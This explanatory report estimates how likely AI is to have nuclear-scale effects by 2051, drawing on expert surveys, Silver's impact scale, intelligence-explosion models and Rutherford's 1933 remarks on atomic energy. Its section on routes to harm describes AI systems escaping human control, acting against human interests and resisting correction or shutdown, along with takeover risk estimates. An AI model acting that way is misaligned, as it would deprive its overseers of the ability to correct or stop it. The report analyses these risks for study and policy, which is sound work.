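# Could AI Bring Change on the Scale of Nuclear Weapons Within 25 Years? The Evidence and How to State the Uncertainty

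## What is being forecast, and how large a change would count

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability and how that will affect society. Predictions range from AI becoming a useful, ordinary technology, about as important as the internet, to machines taking control of the world from humans. Nuclear weapons are a convenient benchmark between the two because hardly anyone disputes that they changed the world, and they did so quickly. The question is how likely it is that by about 2051, twenty-five years from now, AI will have changed the world at least as much as nuclear weapons did.

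The question has two unknowns, the date of the change and its size, and a view about one does not settle the other. A person may feel fairly sure that AI will match skilled office workers by 2035 but have no idea whether that would matter as much as the internet or as much as agriculture. Someone who is certain that AI will eventually transform everything may still think 2051 is too soon. Most published forecasts give a date for a level of ability that the forecaster chose. Answering the question about 2051 also requires judging how much change that ability would cause and how long the change would take.

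### Capability, deployment and change in society

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasts often run together. The first is capability, when a system with the ability in question exists, probably inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know about it, and laboratory tests may not settle whether the ability is real. The second is deployment, when people build the system into widely used products and ways of working. The third is change in society, when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power between states. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers checked it.

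The gaps between these stages can be long. When American factories electrified, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. If AI followed the same course, an ability that firms began to adopt in 2030 would show up in productivity figures between 2050 and 2070. A forecaster could therefore be right about the technology and still have to answer "no" for 2051.

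There are decent reasons to expect AI to move faster than electricity. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable systems might also help deploy themselves. But the ChatGPT figure is mostly evidence about the delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and reorganising a firm around a chatbot is a much larger change than trying one.

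Sarma and colleagues point out that computer scientists tend to forecast AI capabilities, while economists forecast economic change. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

Nuclear weapons went through the stages in an unusual way. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki within four weeks of the first test in July 1945, and the weapons reshaped relations between states for decades without being used in war again. A dangerous ability can matter a great deal even when very few people have it. So the long lag of electrification is a reasonable guide to AI's economic effects but probably a poor one to its military effects.

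### Four targets with very different dates

Forecasters mostly aim at one of four targets.

The researcher Holden Karnofsky originally defined transformative AI, in 2016, as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers have used different thresholds. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, define it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report for European policymakers, found uses of the term that ranged from the reorganisation of single industries to a new industrial revolution, and settled on "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Under that definition, a large shift in military power would count even if the economy hardly changed, so the definition is closer to the nuclear comparison than one based on work.

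Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at most or all cognitive work. Here too, the exact definition matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, uses a strict one. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for when a majority of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

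Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. The poll was small and its respondents were different people, so the wording can't explain the whole difference from the earlier forecasts. Still, people use the term AGI both for something that already exists and for something they expect around 2050.

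The other two targets come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is possible, and the HLMI question includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The blogger thezvi observes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the HLMI question sets a very high bar because it covers physical tasks as well as intellectual ones.

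Researchers expect full automation of labor (FAOL) decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although FAOL should logically arrive no later than HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. In the newest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The previous survey gave 2047 and 2116. In 2016, the forecasts were 45 and 120 years away.

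Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the survey's wording, which covers only whether the machines could be built, though respondents may have read deployment into the question anyway. The researchers who ran the survey say that the reason is unclear, and that differences in definition and in how the questions were asked may contribute. AI Impacts put the HLMI question to some respondents and the FAOL question to others, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. But it matters for a question about 2051, because the even-odds date is nine years before the deadline under one wording and 47 years after it under the other. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

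Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested more cleanly how much the threshold matters by asking the same people about several thresholds. They collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of all the tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical human. The median answer for a 50% chance was 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% of tasks (32.5 if a single broadly capable system had to do them all), and 50 years for 99%. Counted from 2018, those answers run from 2028 to 2068. The dates are too old to rely on now, but the spread between them comes from changing the threshold, not from disagreement among experts.

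### A scale for the size of the change

None of these definitions compares AI with nuclear weapons directly. The statistician Nate Silver offers a way to do so in his book *On the Edge*. His Technological Richter Scale ranks inventions from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. The bottom half covers small things, from a half-formed thought in the shower at level 1 to a product that matters within its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper, at level 5. thezvi's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes Silver's account of the upper levels.

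| Level | What belongs there | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | On the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the microwave oven, the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of its decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
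| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humans' dominant position, or another form of "technological singularity" |

Silver borrowed two properties from the earthquake scale. His scale is logarithmic, with each step up representing ten times the impact, and larger events are proportionally rarer, with about ten level 6 inventions for every level 7. The Forecasting Research Institute's names for levels 7, 8 and 9 (technology of the decade, century and millennium) follow the same factor of ten.

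No instrument measures inventions as seismometers measure earthquakes, so people have to place them on the scale by judgement, and they disagree. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s. thezvi thought that absurd and ran reader polls that matched it against various level 6 inventions, then moved it down to a low 6 at best after it lost badly. In the same polls, electricity easily beat the internet and the car, although all three are at level 8. In practice, each level is a loose group of examples, less precise than the tenfold steps between levels suggest.

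Even so, the scale narrows the question for 2051 mostly to whether AI gets from 8 to 9 or beyond. Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall can still grant that AI will end up "only internet big", which is an 8. When GPT-4 was still the standard for leading models, thezvi argued that an 8 was already certain even without major further improvement. Agriculture is a 9, so Karnofsky's original test for transformative AI lands at about the same level as nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an average probability of 35% to AI reaching 9 or beyond by 2040. Some people, including thezvi, doubt that AI could reach 9 without soon going on to 10.

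### Why nuclear weapons are an odd 9

Silver calls nuclear weapons an odd case. People living in a superpower, protected by its arsenal, may hardly notice them from day to day, though he adds that someone in Ukraine might feel differently. He places them at 9 because of their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. In his account, nuclear weapons were the first invention that could destroy humanity, and even a modest chance of that greatly affects the sum, whether or not a nuclear war ever happens.

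Silver's level 9 mixes realised impact with possible harm. The printing press and agriculture rank that high because of what people did with them, while nuclear weapons do largely because of the harm they could cause. AI could meet either test without meeting the other.

Suppose that by 2051 AI does most paid work, the economy has grown several times over, and no AI system has come close to causing a catastrophe. That is a 9 on realised impact. Now suppose that daily life in 2051 looks much like 2026 with better software, but a few governments hold AI systems that could kill a large part of humanity and have not yet used them. By Silver's reasoning about nuclear weapons, that is also a 9, even though data on output and wages would not show it.

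The two readings also differ in timing. The potential for harm requires only that AI reach the capability stage and that a few owners have it, so it could arrive years before any broad change in society. It is also harder to confirm, because people in 2051 can measure economic growth more easily than the size of a risk that never came to pass. Even the date when nuclear weapons became a 9 is debatable, since the few bombs that existed in 1945 could not have destroyed humanity, but the arsenals of later decades might have. Forecasters who say AI will be "as big as nuclear weapons" should specify which reading they mean.

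### Reading a forecast of a date

A forecast of when AI will reach some level is often called a timeline. It should be a probability distribution, in which the forecaster spreads 100% over all the possible dates and "never". Here is a made-up example for AI reaching level 9.

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Cumulative chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 10% |
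| 2032–2036 | 20% | 30% |
| 2037–2041 | 12% | 42% |
| 2042–2046 | 8% | 50% |
| 2047–2051 | 6% | 56% |
| 2052–2091 | 34%, spread evenly | 90% |
| After 2091, or never | 10% | 100% |

The cumulative probability for a year is the chance that the event has happened by then, so it never falls over time. The median is the year it reaches 50%, here 2046. The mode is the single most likely year, here somewhere in 2032–2036, say 2034. The 80% interval runs from the year the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the year it reaches 90%, here 2031 to 2091.

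The same forecast can thus be summarized accurately in several ways. In this one, 2034 is the most likely year for level 9 AI to arrive, the odds of it arriving by 2046 are even, and there is a 70% chance that it will not exist by the end of 2036. The most likely year (the mode) comes well before the even-odds year (the median) because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The relevant figure for the question about 2051 is the cumulative chance by that year, which is 56%.

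Published forecasts usually give only a few points on the probability curve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The median is therefore 2047, and 2027 is the early end of the 80% interval.

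Some forecasts are also conditional: they assume that something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 for AGI assumes that a majority of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the median forecast is a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 80% of 50%, or 40%, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts. The same arithmetic puts the unconditional median between 2050 and 2065, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel said.

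## Arguments from mechanism: how AI could have effects as large as nuclear weapons

One way to judge the chances for 2051 is to work out how AI could reach level 9 of Silver's scale at all, and then to check each step. The usual argument is a chain with four links:

1. AI systems become good enough to do most of the research that produces better AI.
2. The better systems speed up that research again, so progress feeds on itself.
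3. The resulting systems speed up science and engineering in general, and decades of new technology arrive within a few years.
4. Some of that technology can destroy on the scale of nuclear weapons, or shifts power as much as nuclear weapons did.

If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. The chance of nuclear-sized effects would be at least that high, because AI could also have them without every link. For example, a terrorist group that used an AI system to design a pandemic virus would not need any of the first three.

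Many writers call the second link an intelligence explosion, a period in which years of AI progress take months or less. Most of the technical dispute is about this link, but the argument depends on the third link more than people tend to assume.

### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They compare the growth of the world's human research effort, about 4% a year, with that of AI research effort, which would grow about 25-fold a year on current trends. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers who could make the same contribution.

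The figure of 25 is the product of two annual growth rates. The computing power ("compute") available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work that a given amount of compute can do, at a fixed level of ability, grows about tenfold. The evidence given for the second rate is a fall in prices. Using GPT-3.5 in late 2022 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), and less than three years later a faster and better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

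While AI does only a small share of research, its fast growth adds little to total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, one more year of growth at the same rate would multiply the total by 13. Human effort alone, growing at 4% a year, would take 65 years to increase that much.

However, the claim requires far less than 25-fold growth. A century of human research growing at 4% a year adds up to about 1,260 times the world's current annual research. To fit that much work into a decade, total research effort would have to roughly double every year. This wide margin helps explain why MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a century's progress in a decade even if AI does not speed up its own development, the growth of compute stops soon and algorithms improve more slowly than they do now.

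The argument is weakest in the step from research effort to progress. A thousand researchers working for a year can't always match a hundred working for ten years, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the acceleration would be uneven. They expect it to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in particle physics and drug development. The same limits could slow weapons development, since weapons are mostly physical objects that somebody has to build and test.

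They also argue that the pace itself would be dangerous. To illustrate, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

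This acceleration matters because human thought and most institutions would stay at their present speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to living through the same century of technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. On this view, AI could have an effect as large as nuclear weapons even if no single invention matched the bomb, because governments would face many smaller inventions with too little time to respond to each.

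### Three routes to harm on a nuclear scale

The most direct route is for AI to give more people access to new weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which also has both civilian and destructive uses. They worry that AI systems with expert skill in virology or hacking would let terrorist groups make biological weapons or attack power grids and other critical infrastructure, which only great powers have been able to do until now. MacAskill and Moorhouse add drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has yet thought of.

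Scarce uranium helped keep nuclear weapons in a few hands. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips much like uranium, by tracking the chips and stopping smugglers. They also want governments to guard the weights of the strongest models (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a model). The comparison with uranium is weaker for weights, because a thief can copy them without removing anything.

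AI could also give one state a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of such advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most ways, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but would still fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer need to fear them. AI might help a state find submarines in a "transparent ocean", locate every mobile missile launcher, or build missile defences that work. Any technology that ended nuclear deterrence would arguably be as important as nuclear weapons.

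*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, considers a case in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry part of its nuclear arsenal. In this case, before the last one first deploys, the science of detecting submarines would be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected by the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption for illustration, and the example has the same gap as the argument above, since a navy would still have to manufacture the sensors and place them in the ocean.

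A decisive advantage could also cause harm before anyone had it, because a government that expected a rival to gain one might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers will hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

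The remaining route is loss of human control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. Research feedback makes this more likely because safety researchers would have less time to find faults in each generation of systems before the next arrived, and because people would understand less and less of the work that AI systems did for one another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of losing control, although Anthropic is one of the companies developing them.

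Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects realistic policies to lower that risk, but still considers the remaining risk exceptionally high. These estimates, from lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), are one well-informed person's judgement and depend on how developers behave.

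Some of these routes depend on more of the chain than others. The biological weapons route requires the least of it, perhaps only somewhat better systems than those of 2026 and a group that wants to use them. A strategic monopoly probably requires the whole chain, since a rival with similar AI a year later would otherwise have time to catch up.

### A model of the feedback loop

Whether AI research could keep speeding itself up depends on the relative strength of two effects. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement takes more research than the one before, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A small model shows which effect is stronger.

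Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. Cumulative research is all the effort ever put into improving that efficiency. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research effort per month is proportional to efficiency.

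The time that each doubling takes follows in four steps:

1. By the definition of r, efficiency doubles once when cumulative research doubles 1/r times, which means when it grows by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling needs growth by the same factor, but from a total that is already 2^(1/r) times larger. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one.
3. Efficiency has meanwhile doubled, so the AI researchers work through it twice as fast.
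4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months. That is a little faster than the doubling every seven and a half months implied by the threefold annual improvement that MacAskill and Moorhouse report for training algorithms.

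| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | about 10 days | 1.7 years |

At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so all the doubling times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months with the unrounded ratio. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite at that point. No real technology can do that, so something outside the model must stop the acceleration before then.

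MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier, counting both extra chips and better algorithms. Over those 17 to 20 doublings, models went from writing grammatical nonsense to answering difficult questions about law and science. At r = 1.2, another 20 doublings with no additional chips would take about four years, roughly as long as the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The next 20 would take five months. An intelligence explosion with r only slightly above 1 might therefore look unremarkable for most of its duration.

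The border at r = 1 is also less sharp than it sounds. Ten doublings take 71 months at r = 0.95 and 52 months at r = 1.05, and people living through them could hardly tell the two apart. Even a loop that slows down can produce large gains by 2051. If AI took over all AI research in 2031 and r were 0.7, efficiency would double nine times by 2051, a gain of about 500-fold.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

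This way of thinking comes partly from Forethought, a research group. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows, measured by the number of human researchers. It finds that software probably improves faster, which puts r above 1. If so, the first systems that could fully automate AI development might lead to dramatically better ones within months.

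*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Under the paper's condition, the loop accelerates on its own if the product of three quantities is more than 1.

The return to research is r, which Cunningham and colleagues set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. To measure how much efficiency raises AI ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Their figure of 6.5 means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The last quantity is how much each extra point increases research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate how large it must be for the product to pass 1. Each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

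Cunningham and colleagues compare this with figures from the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit for engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's own engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

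If we put their numbers into the simple model, at 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, instead of the 100% assumed above. With r = 1, each doubling then takes 1.35 times as long as the last, the same as in the row for r = 0.7. Without other inputs, today's loop would gradually slow down. AI keeps improving quickly because companies keep adding chips, data and people.

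Two of the economists call the calibration behind "not yet" very loose and a first draft in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The result is sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, for which Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. If the figure is 2.5-fold, which is one estimate for the largest models, the threshold rises to 18%.

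Research inputs are uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. But their 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect each point to have a growing effect, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

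Two weeks after that paper, 22 researchers published a more alarming one, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, because developers can run many copies of an AI system at once. Anthropic reported that AI was already doing 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision.

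*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a report by 董静 (Dong Jing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the paper cites studies of three areas of AI research, with central estimates of r ranging from about 1.2 to 1.9. The researchers estimate from historical data that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing got in the way, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

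That estimate is near the fast end of what the simple model allows. If the doubling time starts at six months, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about 50 months at r = 1.2 and after 19 months at r = 1.9. Reaching that pace within 18 months requires either a high r or a faster start, which a sudden addition of millions of AI researchers might provide.

The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest, because Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work, whereas Chan and colleagues estimate what would happen once AI does all of it. The larger group also says that the explosion has not begun, although Exame reports that they think the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, they describe their evidence as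 preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Several of the researchers work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, which gives them access to evidence that outsiders lack but also a reason to believe that the companies will succeed.

### What the simple model leaves out

The model's only limit is the difficulty of finding ideas, but AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that never fed directly into a product. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand human researchers use may mostly wait for compute. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how much that would help. Whitfill and Wu, two of the nine economists, tried to estimate this from earlier data, and their results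 were inconclusive.

Training a large AI model also takes three months or more, as Exame notes. At r = 1.2, the growth model's doubling time falls to three months after six doublings, a little over two years from the start. From then on, improvements that require training a new AI model would arrive more slowly than the growth model predicts. Some improvements don't require a new model, such as ways to run an existing one with less compute.

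The gains may also depend on continued growth in compute. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until there was enough compute to exploit them, and progress would stop when companies stopped adding chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have discovered algorithms that suit large scales because companies were scaling up and wanted them. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different algorithms and find them.

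If AI automates some parts of AI development much more than others, progress could speed up briefly and then slow. Suppose two steps in building a model cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step became free, the total cost would fall only by half, so efficiency would double just once. AI systems help most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making existing code run faster. They help less with choosing a model's basic design, where tests take longer.

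AI research could differ from other fields in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" abilities, such as programming and mathematics, than in the "broad" abilities that determine its economic effect. The second link in the chain would then hold while the third failed. AI might solve famous mathematical problems while medicine and engineering progressed no faster than before, perhaps for lack of data. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover something useful in other areas, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples.

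The hardest steps to speed up are physical ones, such as building chip factories, power stations and laboratories, running clinical trials and manufacturing weapons. But the software model also leaves out feedback loops that run through the physical world. More capable AI earns money, which buys more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* counts software as one of three important loops, and Chan and colleagues argue that AI-driven improvements in hardware would make an explosion even more likely. These loops are slower than the software one, but 25 years is long enough for them to have an effect.

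None of the bottlenecks is well enough established to settle the matter. In their note for METR, the two economists do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They do not show that one will occur, either. Whether AI can do most research at all may matter more for a 2051 deadline than whether the loop passes its threshold, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's compression argument requires only that AI can do most research.

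### Slow adoption

Even a very capable system changes little if nobody uses it well. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, who often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million dedicated AI chips, which can generate several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain, but they acknowledge that this output has not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of national power.

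Similarly, in a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Slow adoption is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Politics can cause further delays. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of local opposition.

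Like the slow spread of electricity, this is more relevant to AI's economic effects than to the routes to harm. A terrorist group does not have to reorganise an industry to use AI. AI systems might escape human control inside the company that built them, before it had sold them to anyone. The research loop requires adoption only by AI companies, which adopt new systems very quickly.

A decisive military advantage is a harder case, and Danzig's point applies directly to it. A navy that learned from AI how to find submarines would still need ships, sensors, trained crews and commanders who trusted the data. Getting these would take time, which rivals could use to respond. The reply is that competition speeds up adoption. The United States built the atomic bomb within a few years because its leaders feared that Germany would build one first, and a government that thought it was losing an AI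 race might accept similar costs. It might also hand decisions to AI systems earlier than it otherwise would, which would make loss of control more likely.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. According to the article, this picture of a nuclear attack dates from the early Cold War and leaves out what scientists learned later. The article also warns that using it risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race.

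The article proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from any explosion, through a series of effects that are hard to predict. On this view, AI is already disrupting the systems that societies depend on, through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media that make it harder to know what is real.

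This is a good objection to the idea that AI would do harm in a single explosive event, but a weaker one to the claim about the size of its effects. A nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions that caused it, and if AI disrupted food, finance and government on that scale, the effects would easily reach level 9. The comparison with nuclear winter changes where to look for warning signs, because someone who expects a sudden event may overlook a slow build-up of damage. But the article's examples, such as polarisation, are far less severe than famine, and the comparison does not explain how one would lead to the other.

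MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to have enormous effects, but they too reject all-or-nothing thinking. They argue that several other problems, such as who controls AI systems, could matter as much as whether people can make those systems share human aims.

Hendrycks and colleagues also use the nuclear comparison to draw lessons about strategy, where the differences between the two technologies are more troubling. Mutual assured destruction deters a state from using weapons that both sides already have, whereas MAIM is supposed to deter a state from finishing a project. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a system that would give its owner a decisive advantage, or how soon it would do so. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list monitoring rival projects and defining thresholds for escalation among the problems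 without a neat technical solution. If two governments judged the same project differently, one could sabotage it in the belief that this was justified, and the other could see an unprovoked attack.

Pruet and colleagues prefer to compare AI with the early Cold War as a whole, when a range of powerful technologies arrived together. Governments took decades to learn to live with them, with several close calls and a good deal of luck. They point out that general advances such as the marine chronometer and the telegraph have often shifted the balance of power more than any particular weapon. If AI follows that pattern, there may never be a single test or attack that convinces everyone the world has changed, as there was in 1945.

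## Historical evidence: how nuclear weapons were foreseen, and how rare such technologies are

Scientists argued publicly about atomic energy for four decades before the test of July 1945 settled the question. Nuclear weapons are therefore a useful case for forecasting AI, because we can compare what experts expected at each stage with what happened. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects much of the record from letters, notebooks and newspapers. It is a good check on the famous anecdotes, several of which depend on one man's memory.

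### 1933: moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to use atomic energy were "talking moonshine". His remark looks like a blunder because atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki twelve years later.

As Badash and colleagues quote him, Rutherford limited his claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right within that limit, because the best method available, firing protons at lithium with a particle accelerator, used far more energy than it released. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used about six million times as much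 energy as it released. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter made at a particle physics laboratory.

Other versions of Rutherford's statement are less careful. The summary in *Nature* has no such limit, and a 1939 biography quotes him as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) reprint both. Yet around 1930 Rutherford had told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to national defence. In 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons opened new possibilities, if someone could find a way to produce them using little energy.

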